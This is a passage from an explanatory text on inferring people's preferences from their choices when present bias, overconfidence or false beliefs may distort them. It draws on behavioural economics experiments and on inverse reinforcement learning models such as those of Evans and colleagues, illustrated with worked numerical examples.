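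Ben counts the penalty at half, so on the last day he does the task if it costs less than 5, which is again any day except a bad one. On the first day, he expects waiting to cost 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/2 × 10 = 6.25, and counts this at half, or about 3.1, so he too does the task only if the day is easy. Both complete it with probability 1/4 on the first day and, if it is still undone, with probability 1/2 on the second. A naive Ben would do the same, because he would also expect to do the task on the last day unless that day is bad.

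Yet when the first day is ordinary, Anna is right to wait, since acting would cost her 8 and waiting 7.5. Ben makes a mistake by the long-run criterion, because he could have finished for 4 and instead faces an expected cost of 6.25.

Heidhues and Strack show that this holds generally. If completion probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall as the deadline approaches, then for any β and δ, some distribution of daily payoffs reproduces them exactly for a sophisticated person. With minor extra conditions, the same is true for a fully naive person. Because the payoffs are unrecorded, the observer can always offset a change in β by assuming different ones.

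An observer can estimate β by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but the estimate depends on the shape assumed. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a perfectly patient person with β = 1 has five days to complete a task, and each day's payoff comes from a uniform distribution. The observer knows the mean and variance and that δ is 1, but assumes the wrong shape. A normal distribution gives an estimated β of about 0.82, a logistic one about 0.76 and an extreme value distribution, a common choice in applied work, about 0.57. The normal distribution fits so closely that the observer would have no reason to suspect an error. In a variant where the true β is 0.9, the estimates move further from the true value as the number of days grows.

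Even knowing the right family of cost distributions may not help much in inferring β. In another example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and their costs follow log-normal distributions with different parameters. One has β = 1 and the other β = 0.8, but their probabilities of paying on any given day always differ by less than half a percentage point.

The observer can do better by also learning how much a person would pay each day to keep the task open. Someone who waits in hope of a better day should value waiting much less as the days run out, while a present-biased person's valuation falls more slowly. For the patient person with uniform payoffs, five days of this information show only that β is between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the observer knows that δ is 1. With twenty days, the observer can estimate β closely if δ is known, but if it is not, a β of 0.84 still fits the data.

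The theorem concerns one-off tasks whose payoffs follow the same distribution every day. Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still cause much last-minute behaviour, but a platform could not infer present bias merely from seeing users cancel a free trial on the last day.

### Heavy use by people who planned it

Habits seem to offer more evidence than one-off tasks, because people who keep doing something harmful have many chances to stop. The main alternative to present bias as an explanation is Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which people foresee the habit and start anyway. In their model, past use makes a person worse off overall but increases how much they gain from using again.

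Suppose an online game becomes a habit after a year of play and stops being one after a year without play. It gives each player these amounts of utility per year.

| | Plays this year | Does not play this year |
|---|---|---|
| No habit yet | 4 | 0 |
| Already has the habit | −1 | −7 |

Tom is consistently impatient, with β = 1 and δ = 0.7. If he starts playing and never stops, he gains 4 now and loses 1 in every later year. The discounted losses add up to 0.7 + 0.49 + … ≈ 2.3, so his net gain is about 1.7. Playing for one year and then quitting would leave him with 4 − 0.7 × 7 = −0.9. So he starts, plans to continue, and follows that plan.

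Lena is naive, with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.9. She plans to play for one year and then quit, which looks worth 4 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 7 ≈ 1.5. The next year, quitting at once would cost her 7, while playing one more year and then quitting seems to cost only 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 7 ≈ 3.5, so she plays again. She makes the same calculation every year and never quits. By the long-run criterion she loses 5, because she gains 4 in the first year and her discounted later losses add up to 9.

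Their records of play are identical. One way to test the rational theory is to check whether a forward-looking model fits better than one in which people ignore the future. Fang and Wang cite a study of smoking and heavy drinking among late-middle-aged American men in which the forward-looking model fitted better. But that model was built on the assumption that people discount consistently. Lena does think about the future but gives it too little weight, so ruling out complete short-sightedness doesn't rule out present bias.

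Tom and Lena do want different things for next year. If someone asked them now to choose whether to play then, Tom would choose to play and Lena would choose to stop.

### Choosing in advance and again on the day

Experimenters can create this comparison by asking people to make the same choice twice. At first they mostly used money, for example by offering a smaller payment today or a larger one next month. But people don't necessarily enjoy money when they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can spend at any time, so they have little reason to want the cash immediately, even if they are present-biased about everything they buy with it.

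Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) studied choices about work instead of money in *Working over Time*, since people experience effort when they make it. They tracked how the same participants allocated work between dates over time, and compared the results with a companion study of monetary choices. According to the abstract, the monetary choices showed very little inconsistency over time, while the choices about effort showed considerably more present bias.

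Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measured present bias in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 participants decided how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on a future date. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date. The β–δ model predicts this drop between the present and every future date. With ordinary impatience alone, the number of tasks would change gradually as the work moved further away.

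Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at 0.83, a larger bias than a 10 to 12 per cent fall in tasks might suggest. If the pay always arrives later than the work, then when people choose in advance, β applies to both the effort and the pay and cancels out. When the work is immediate, β applies only to the pay, so a β of 0.83 has the same effect as a 17 per cent wage cut. Tasks become more tiresome as they accumulate, so people respond to a wage cut of that size by dropping less than 17 per cent of their tasks. By varying the wage, the experimenters can measure how strongly people respond to pay and then estimate β from the drop in tasks. They could not do this with a record of someone's ordinary working hours, because it would not show how much that person had wanted to work beforehand.

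Optimism could also explain the reversal. People may plan too much work because they wrongly expect to have more free time next week, then cut back when the week is as busy as usual. Gibson, an economist at Williams College, tested this explanation by giving participants in a real-effort experiment information about their own past choices. Their reactions were consistent with optimism and ruled out present bias as the only cause of the inconsistency. This matters for welfare because, if optimism causes the reversal, the day-of choice is better informed than the advance choice, which contains the mistake.

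Experiments may also understate present bias. To encourage truthful answers, experimenters often ask for many choices and carry out one at random, so each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. The experiment included an immediate choice that was certain to count. Estimated present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain, and a viewer choosing the next video at midnight also faces a consequence that is immediate and certain. This is a single experiment in a job market paper, but it suggests that a β estimated with one design may not apply to another.

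### Asking people to predict themselves

Two choices show that a person's preference reversed, but not whether the person expected the reversal. The observer also needs to know what people expect to choose, so Augenblick and Rabin asked participants to predict how much immediate work they would later agree to do, and compared the predictions with their actual choices.

The predictions were much closer to those of a fully naive person than to those of a sophisticated one. An abstract of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* on Rabin's website gives individual estimates, which imply that people understood between 9 and 18 per cent of their present bias. For someone with β = 0.83, this would mean a β̂ of about 0.97 to 0.98. That is close to the 0.99 that Fang and Wang found for mammography, and it rests on much better evidence because the experimenters collected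 the predictions directly instead of inferring them from a model. Naive people's plans are useful evidence of what they want, even though they predict behaviour poorly.

### Paying for a lock

Economists have long treated demand for commitment devices as a sign of sophisticated present bias. Abbring and colleagues suggest that this demand is a better basis for identifying β than exclusion restrictions. Someone who pays to remove an option, and gets nothing else for the money, seems to expect to misuse it.

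With β = 0.5, a pleasure of 6 and a later harm of 10, a sophisticated Petra would pay up to 2 today to block tomorrow night's videos. A fully naive Petra would pay nothing, although she would suffer the same loss.

Even when someone is willing to pay for a lock, the amount is hard to interpret. Petra's undistorted loss from watching is 4, but she offers only 2 because she pays today and discounts the benefit by β. If she could pay tomorrow, she would offer up to 4. A person with β = 0.8, a pleasure of 12.5 and a cost of 15 would also give in at midnight and pay up to 2 today, but loses only 2.5 by watching. A platform comparing the two offers would wrongly conclude that a lock was equally valuable to both people.

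A partly naive Petra expects to watch only if 6 is more than β̂ × 10, where β̂ is what she believes her β will be. If β̂ is 0.59, she wants the lock as much as a sophisticated person does, and if it is 0.61, she sees no use for it. People as naive as Augenblick and Rabin's participants would expect to give in only when the pleasure came within about 3 per cent of the later loss, so almost none of them would pay much for a lock, however common present bias was among them.

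Sophisticated people may also refuse if they value flexibility. Suppose that on some nights there is a live event worth 20 to Petra, which she would be right to watch, and that the lock must cover every night or none. From the day before, missing a live event is a loss of 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, while avoiding an ordinary night of videos is a gain of 2. She will refuse the lock if there are live events on more than about two nights a week. Similarly, in Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer chances of a convenient day.

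So a lack of demand for commitment is weak evidence against present bias, and it is unclear whether demand for commitment is evidence of it. In *Working over Time*, participants who showed more present bias in allocating work were also more likely to want a binding commitment, as the theory predicts. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) found a very different pattern in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and then exercised more. But about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one that penalised them for going too often.

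Present bias cannot explain both choices. Someone who expects to skip the gym too often has no use for a penalty on going. Carrera and colleagues also measured participants' actual and perceived time inconsistency separately, and found little association between either and the decision to sign up. They attribute much of the demand to mistaken beliefs and to noise in how people valued the contracts. If people misjudge a contract's value by a random amount, some will accept a contract that leaves them worse off.

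When Carrera and colleagues made participants more aware of time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. On the usual theory, naive people who learn about their present bias should want commitment more. Perhaps demand fell because the information also made people doubt that a contract would change their behaviour. Using a β–δ model of gym attendance, the researchers estimated that offering the contracts made participants worse off on balance, and that paying people for each visit would achieve the same average increase in exercise more efficiently. Both estimates depend on the model, unlike the finding that people signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less.

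Commitment can also harm someone who is present-biased and partly aware of it. Suppose Petra's β is 0.5, but she believes it is 0.55, and she can set a fine to pay the day after any late night. She thinks a fine of 1 will be enough, because 0.55 × (10 + 1) = 6.05, slightly more than the pleasure of 6. At midnight the next day's loss and the fine together count for only 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, so she watches anyway. The fine would have had to be more than 2 to stop her. She ends up with 6 − 11 = −5, instead of the −4 she would have had without the fine.

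*When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment on savings whose results fit this pattern. Low-income people could open an account in which they chose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for missing it. The accounts raised average savings considerably, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money. One explanation the paper offers is that people chose penalties too small to hold them to the plan.

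## Inferring preferences from choices based on false beliefs

Most methods of estimating β assume that people know what their options will lead to. When they don't, an observer can easily mistake a false belief for an unusual preference.

Suppose Nora has a persistent rash and buys a herbal remedy for 3 units of money. A cure would be worth 10 to her, and she believes the remedy works with probability 0.5, so she expects a net gain of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. The true probability is 0.05, so her expected net gain is actually 0.05 × 10 − 3 = −2.5.

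An analyst sees the purchase and knows that the remedy rarely works. If the analyst assumes that Nora knows this too, her choice implies that she values a cure at 3/0.05 = 60 or more, and the analyst would conclude that the purchase was good for her.

An analyst who watches Nora's choices at different prices can learn that she would pay up to 5, so her belief multiplied by her valuation is 5. Many pairs of numbers have that product, so the analyst still can't separate her belief from her valuation.

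| Probability Nora believes | Value of a cure to her | Most she would pay | True worth of buying at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | +2 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −2.75 |

All four rows predict the same purchases of the remedy, but they imply different things for other decisions. A clinic treatment that works 40 per cent of the time and costs 20 would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = +20 to the Nora in the first row and 0.4 × 10 − 20 = −16 to the real Nora. To tell the rows apart, the analyst needs information about her beliefs or her values from a source other than these purchases.

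### Asking people what they believe

The simplest solution is to ask people to state their beliefs as numerical probabilities, as Charles Manski recommended in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). Economists had long distrusted survey answers and usually assumed that people's expectations were correct. Manski argued that choices alone cannot test this assumption. If Nora would pay up to 5 for the remedy and says that it has a 0.5 chance of working, a cure must be worth 5/0.5 = 10 to her.

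This works only if Nora acts on the probability she states. People sometimes say "50 per cent" when they mean they have no idea. If she says 0.5 but acts on 0.25, the analyst will value a cure at 10 when it is worth 20 to her. The questions also have to cover every belief that affects her choice. If she thinks the remedy also helps her sleep, she is paying partly for better sleep, and the analyst will overestimate how much she wants to be rid of the rash.

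### Giving people information

Another approach is to correct the belief and see what people choose afterwards. If Nora comes to believe the true probability, 0.05, the most she will pay for the remedy falls from 5 to 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 0.05 gives the value of a cure, 10. She had overvalued the remedy by the difference between the two prices, 4.5.

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) inferred people's preferences between lightbulbs from choices that may have rested on false beliefs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and last about eight times as long, yet many Americans still bought incandescents. They might have disliked the fluorescent bulbs or not realised how much money the bulbs would save them.

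In an online experiment, 1,533 people from a nationally representative panel had $10 each to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 pairs of prices. The treatment group then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with fluorescents, including electricity. The control group read about lightbulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then made the 15 choices, most of them for the second time, and the experimenters carried out one randomly selected choice.

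Before reading the information, people would pay on average $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. The information raised this premium by $2.30. It also increased the share choosing the fluorescent bulb when both packages cost the same by about 12 percentage points, to 77 per cent. The rest still preferred the incandescents after reading that the incandescents would cost $40 more to use.

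Allcott and Taubinsky interpret the $2.30 as the average size of people's mistake. This assumes that the information they gave participants was a "pure nudge", meaning that it corrected every false belief about energy costs, drew full attention to those costs and had no other effect. They describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, and they checked some of the ways it could fail. Participants might have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the experimenters, so one version of the treatment also mentioned the bulb's drawbacks, such as its mercury and slow warm-up. The effect of this version was statistically indistinguishable from that of the version without the drawbacks. A quiz tested whether people had taken in the $40 difference, and 89 per cent eventually typed the right answer, although some did so only after being told it.

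A quiz cannot show whether people believed the figure, though, and partial belief can badly distort the inference. Suppose Nora hears that the remedy works 5 per cent of the time but only half trusts the source, so she now puts the chance at 27.5 per cent and will pay up to 2.75. An analyst who thinks she has accepted the correction will value a cure at 2.75/0.05 = 55, which is almost as wrong as the original 60. A warning can also reduce her willingness to pay by more than her mistake had raised it, if it embarrasses her out of buying.

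The setting matters too. When Allcott and Taubinsky gave similar information to shoppers in a home improvement store, they found no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and could rule out an increase of more than about 5 percentage points with 90 per cent confidence. The shoppers may have had little left to learn because they had already seen the information on display in the store. Or they may have been too distracted to absorb it, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about how mistaken they were.

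Even when buyers receive perfect information, an observer who looks only at total sales can misjudge how mistaken they were. Suppose the two packages cost the same. One shopper thinks the fluorescent bulb is worth $1 more than the incandescents when it is really worth $1 less to him, and another makes the reverse mistake. After learning the truth, they swap purchases, so sales do not change even though each had been wrong by $2. In the online experiment, information increased fluorescent sales near the market price by about as much as a $0.94 price cut would have, but the people close to switching at that price had raised their valuations by $2.11 on average. This was measurable only because the researchers had recorded each person's choices before and after the information. A platform that tested a warning on a random half of its users and compared total viewing time would have only the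 equivalent of total sales.

The individual valuations also matter for policy. Under the pure-nudge assumption, Allcott and Taubinsky estimated that a subsidy of about $3 per fluorescent bulb would be best for consumers. They did not think mistaken beliefs and inattention alone could justify banning incandescents, because many informed people would still pay considerably more for them.

### Letting people try the alternative

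Some beliefs are hard to correct with facts alone: someone who thinks a rival product is worse may need to use it to find out. In a field experiment with American desktop users, Hunt Allcott and co-authors paid some Google users to switch to Microsoft's Bing for two weeks (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2025). Those who accepted came to think better of Bing, and a substantial minority wanted to keep using it. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine moved few of them to Bing, which suggests that the effort of switching was not the main reason they had stayed with Google.

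The trial suggests that many people had underestimated Bing, but only if it changed what they believed about Bing and not how useful Bing was to them. Two weeks is also long enough for people to get used to a new layout or stop noticing which search engine their browser opens. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many did not change it back, which the researchers attribute partly to inattention. People who accepted payment may also have been less attached to Google than those who refused.

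People learn from a trial only about consequences they can recognise while it lasts. Nora would learn little from one course of the remedy, because it would fail half the time even if her belief were correct.

### Working out beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer who already knows what someone wants can infer what that person believes from their actions. Suppose Nora can buy a ticket that pays 10 if the remedy cures a stranger with the same rash. If she is neutral about risk and will pay up to 5 for the ticket, she must think the remedy has a 0.5 probability of curing the stranger. The observer can then infer how much she values a cure from the most she will pay for the remedy.

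Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a version of this for people controlling a machine. Their method first watches a person attempt tasks with known goals and estimates what the person thinks each control does. It then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals in other tasks. They assume that people usually choose the action that looks best to them, but not always:

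probability of action a in situation s = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum covers all the available actions. Q(s, a) is the value the person expects from action a, including both immediate and later rewards. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods calculate Q from the actions' real effects. Reddy and colleagues instead calculate it from what the person thinks the actions do, and look for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable.

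A single task is not enough to infer what someone believes their actions do. If they are trying to reach one square on a grid, the belief that every button leads to that square would explain anything they press. Giving them several targets rules out this explanation, because no button can lead to all of them.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a user on a seven-by-seven grid who was confused about which button to press to move in each direction. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong goals because it assumes that the user understands the buttons. When they estimated the user's beliefs first, they recovered the goals accurately. Estimating goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first.

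They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers then added software that replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

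Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they had estimated the players' beliefs correctly. This evidence is fairly weak because the software also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help anyone with slow reactions. A player who understands the physics perfectly but presses the button too late can look like one who believes that the game is slower. The method attributes to false beliefs any mistakes that its model of random error cannot explain, so it relies on people acting almost optimally on their beliefs. It also requires tasks with known goals, and a platform rarely knows what someone opening a video app is trying to achieve.

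### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer, even though it brings beliefs into every choice. They consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor can mistakenly treat someone who is well or fail to treat someone who is ill. Let c be the loss from the first mistake and 1 − c the loss from the second.

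If every test were perfect, the doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, whatever the value of c, so an observer could not learn from these decisions how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. Now suppose the tests give only a probability q that the patient is having a heart attack. Not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c) and treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, so treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. If the doctor treats all patients with a risk of 20 per cent or more and no others, c is 0.2, which means the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

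The observer learns most from patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin of error takes about twice as many decisions. The observer needs more decisions if few patients have risks near the threshold.

The doctor does not have to use all the available information. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can still recover c if the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, as long as the doctor uses those two measurements as well as possible. The observer may not even need to know which information the doctor ignores, although the observer must then see more decisions, and an additional technical condition must hold.

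However, the result assumes that the doctor and the observer both know how symptoms relate to heart attacks. A doctor who ignores the blood tests can still meet this assumption by being right about how often patients with a given blood pressure are ill. Suppose instead that c is 0.4 but the doctor thinks each patient's risk is twice what it really is. The doctor treats anyone whose risk seems to be at least 40 per cent, so anyone whose true risk is at least 20 per cent. The observer will conclude that c is 0.2 and that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true ratio is 1.5. Seeing more decisions would make the observer more confident of the wrong answer. The analyst who thought Nora valued a cure at 60 made the same error.

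### False beliefs about one's own future conduct

People can also be wrong about their own future behaviour. Augenblick and Rabin's transcription experiment found this for tedious work, and *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) found it for loans in Mexico City. Borrowers handed over gold jewellery and received 70 per cent of its gold value in cash, at 7 per cent interest a month. They had 105 days, including a grace period, to repay or renew the loan. If they did neither, the lender kept the jewellery and anything they had already paid.

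Before taking out the loan, borrowers put their chance of getting the jewellery back at 92 per cent on average. Among those with the standard contract, 54 per cent avoided losing it. Nearby shops would have paid the full gold value, and 29 per cent of those who lost their jewellery had made payments towards recovering it. Both facts make it less likely that many borrowers were selling their gold and never intended to repay.

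The researchers tested an alternative contract that required three monthly instalments and charged a 2 per cent fee on late ones. Each day, a computer assigned each branch to offer only the standard contract, only the instalment contract, or a choice between them. Compulsory instalments reduced borrowers' average financial cost by 183 pesos, from 942, and the share who lost their jewellery by 7.7 percentage points, from 44 per cent. Yet only 11 per cent of borrowers given a choice chose instalments.

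Perhaps the other 89 per cent knew that instalments would not help them. The design makes it possible to check. Where instalments were compulsory, costs were about 171 pesos lower than where borrowers could choose. The 11 per cent who would choose instalments had the same contract in both cases, so the whole difference came from the other 89 per cent. They therefore saved an average of 171/0.89, or about 192 pesos each. (This assumes that a contract has the same effect whether or not the borrower chose it.)

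Ordinary impatience is an unlikely explanation, because borrowers would need an annual discount rate of over 1,000 per cent to prefer the standard contract. DiTraglia and colleagues therefore compared present bias with overconfidence. Naive present-biased people would turn down helpful instalments, as they do other commitment devices. Overconfident people would be sure of recovering their jewellery, so they would see no reason to guard against losing it. Under either explanation, the affected group should gain more than other people from compulsory instalments.

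| Borrowers who would not choose instalments | Average saving in pesos | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 87 | −307 to 481 |
| Not present-biased | 202 | 29 to 374 |
| Certain of recovering the jewellery | 216 | 78 to 354 |
| Not certain | 46 | −133 to 227 |

The estimates favour overconfidence, but neither difference is statistically significant. The measure of present bias was also poor, since it relied on hypothetical questions about money. The two explanations also overlap, because naive present bias can itself make people overconfident about repaying on time. The survey could not separate people who misjudged their own discipline from people who misjudged their future income.

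DiTraglia and colleagues suggest that people who were certain of recovering their jewellery responded to instalments because the lender could collect late fees only from people who recovered it. Someone certain of recovery expects to pay the whole fee for being late, while someone who puts the chance at one half expects to pay only half of it on average. People who are certain also see no risk of losing money that they pay early. The explanation fits another part of the experiment, in which borrowers promised to pay monthly but faced no fee, and the promises had no detectable effect.

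The borrowers' refusals reveal little about how much they valued their jewellery. Protection against losing a necklace is worth nothing to someone who sees no risk of losing it, however much she loves it. When asked directly, borrowers valued their jewellery at nearly twice its gold value on average.

None of this proves that compulsory instalments made people better off. Paying early can be hard for someone short of cash, and a borrower who misses the instalments but still recovers the jewellery pays late fees and gets nothing in return. When DiTraglia and colleagues included a cost of 7 per cent a month on money paid early, the average saving fell from 183 to 107 pesos. They describe the evidence of a welfare gain as suggestive. They also note that overconfidence is not universal among people who take out expensive loans, citing a 2022 study in which American payday borrowers underestimated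 their rate of future borrowing by only 4 percentage points.

### When the observer does not know who is right

In the cases of the remedy, the lightbulbs and the pawn loans, the observer could check people's beliefs against the facts, but sometimes the facts are in dispute. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a welfare criterion for such disputes in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014). It classifies an outcome as inefficient only if it is inefficient under each person's beliefs and every weighted average of them, and as efficient only if it is efficient under all of those beliefs. If the outcome is efficient under some of them and inefficient under others, the criterion does not classify it.

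It is most useful when people bet against each other. Suppose Nora's brother Paul thinks the remedy has a 0.05 chance of working. He agrees to pay her 15 if it cures her, and she agrees to pay him 5 if it doesn't. They also pay a doctor 1 each to decide who won. Nora expects to gain 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 4, and Paul expects to gain 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 15 − 1 = 3, so both are happy to bet. But together they are certain to lose the 2 they pay the doctor, because whatever one wins the other pays. Whichever probability is correct, they could cancel the bet, make a suitable side payment and both be better off. An observer can therefore call the bet wasteful without knowing whether the remedy works.

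The criterion is much less useful for judging Nora's purchase. Suppose the price just covers the seller's costs, so only she gains or loses. Buying is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.3, but the weighted averages of her belief and Paul's range from 0.05 to 0.5, so the criterion doesn't settle whether she should buy. If a choice affects only the chooser and is best by the chooser's own beliefs, the criterion can never classify it as a mistake, because those beliefs are always among the ones it covers. The observer needs evidence about the remedy to call Nora's purchase a mistake.

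## Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

The methods described so far estimate one unknown by making assumptions about the others, but an observer often has no basis for those assumptions in ordinary life. Someone who walks past a café and ends up in a donut shop may prefer donuts, may have given in to temptation, or may wrongly believe that the café is closed.

Evans and colleagues modelled a person who could have any of these features. They then calculated which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases would make the person's actions likely.

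### A model of a fallible chooser

In the simplest version, the person knows everything relevant and does not discount the future. The choice rule is the one that Reddy and colleagues used, with an added number α. In situation s, the probability of action a is proportional to

exp(α × EU(s, a))

where EU(s, a) is the action's expected utility. The number α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With α = 0 they choose at random. If two options are worth 2 and 1.8, someone with α = 1 picks the better one about 55 per cent of the time, and someone with α = 10 about 88 per cent of the time.

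Evans and colleagues add present bias through hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a payoff at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1, payoffs now and one, two and three steps away have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The weights fall more gradually than in the β–δ model but produce the same kind of reversal. If a step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so they would rather wait the extra day for the $110.

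The value of an action at delay d is then

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U(s, a) is the immediate utility, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the person expects to do there. To value a step towards the café, people have to predict whether they will keep walking, and this is where naive and sophisticated people differ. A naive person predicts a′ as if they would still be looking at the options from a distance, with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated person predicts a′ with a delay of 0, because by then the next situation will be the present. When either of them actually acts, the delay is 0, so only the sophisticated person predicts correctly.

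People in the model may also be unsure what the world is like. They start with a probability p(s) for each possible state of the world and revise it after an observation o by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a noodle shop is open and then sees dark windows. If open shops have dark windows 10 per cent of the time and closed ones 80 per cent of the time, their confidence falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or about 53 per cent.

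Five things therefore describe a person: their initial beliefs p(s), their utilities U, their type Y (not discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount strength k and the reliability α. Evans and colleagues call the whole combination θ. The observer gives each θ a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions if that θ were true:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

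The result is a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination instead of picking one. Evans and colleagues used priors that were uniform within fixed limits.

These limits matter because choices in such a model depend on α and the utilities only through their product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a closely related model, treats a change in the person's reliability as a rescaling of their rewards. If one person cares twice as much as another about the same options but chooses half as reliably, the two behave identically. They also rank the options the same way, but an observer cannot tell from their choices how much is at stake for each.

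### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues apply the model to a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch, D1, is close to the starting point, and the other, D2, is just off the shortest route to the café. Alice follows that route, turns off near the end and eats at D2. Her choice is strange because D1 was closer if she wanted a donut, and she should have kept going if she wanted the café.

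Naive present bias would explain it. Each restaurant in the model has an immediate utility and a delayed one, which arrives a step later. For illustration, suppose a donut gives 10 at once and then −9, a total of 1, while the café gives 4 at once and then another 4, a total of 8. With k = 1, the options have these values:

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Steps from the turning | Value at the turning |
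|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop D1 | 3 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Donut shop D2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Café, shortest route | 6 | 1.07 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Café, by a detour | 8 | 0.84 | – | – |

Alice sets out for the café because it looks best from her starting point. At the turning, the donut is only a step away and looks better, so she gives in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She predicts that the shortest route would end at D2, which is worth only 0.50 to her now, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to D1.

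The observer has to reason backwards from Alice's walk to her preferences. Suppose k and the donut's utilities are known, her choices contain no noise, and the café gives half its utility on arrival and the other half one step later. Alice would set out for the café only if its total utility were above about 5.2, and would turn off for donuts only if it were below about 8.9. So if Alice is naive, she prefers the café to donuts, but not by enough to resist them. The posterior that Evans and colleagues calculated has the same shape. Their other explanation of her walk is that her choices are very noisy.

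Beth's walk has another possible explanation, because her detour passes the noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have gone there for noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. An observer who doesn't know whether she knew it was closed has to infer her belief and her preference together. If she was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, the observer can't tell from her walk whether she likes them. The analyst who tried to value Nora's cure from her purchases faced the same ambiguity.

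### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice is fictional, so Evans and colleagues compared their model's conclusions with those of people who saw the same walks. In their first experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk on a three-point scale. They had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and knew the walker had accurate information. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking long walks. The set-up favoured these answers because it had largely ruled out false beliefs and a preference for donuts.

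In the second experiment, the judges saw only one walk and did not know whether the walker was well informed. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people about Alice and 40 about Beth, and sorted their written explanations into categories. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences now ranked above temptation, both among the judges and in the model. One person suggested, for instance, that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop.

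The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of utilities. In the example above, the café's total has to lie between 5.2 and 8.9 for Alice to set out for it and then give in, and between about 6.6 and 8.9 for Beth to take the detour. An explanation that works for a wide range of utilities makes the walk more probable overall. This is a sensible way to reason from one walk, but a present-biased person may therefore look misinformed or simply fond of donuts until the observer has seen them choose several times.

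The third experiment showed three walks by the same person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, whereas an observer who assumed that people choose what they like most, apart from random error, would conclude that the person prefers donuts. The café trip was Beth's detour, which makes sense for someone trying to avoid donuts, and the trips to a donut shop could be lapses. The probability depends on the prior, and rises if the observer starts out thinking that very unreliable choosers are rare.

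Of 50 judges, 54 per cent also said that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 percentage points. But with 27 of 50 judges, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95 per cent margin is about 14. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 68 per cent, which includes an even split.

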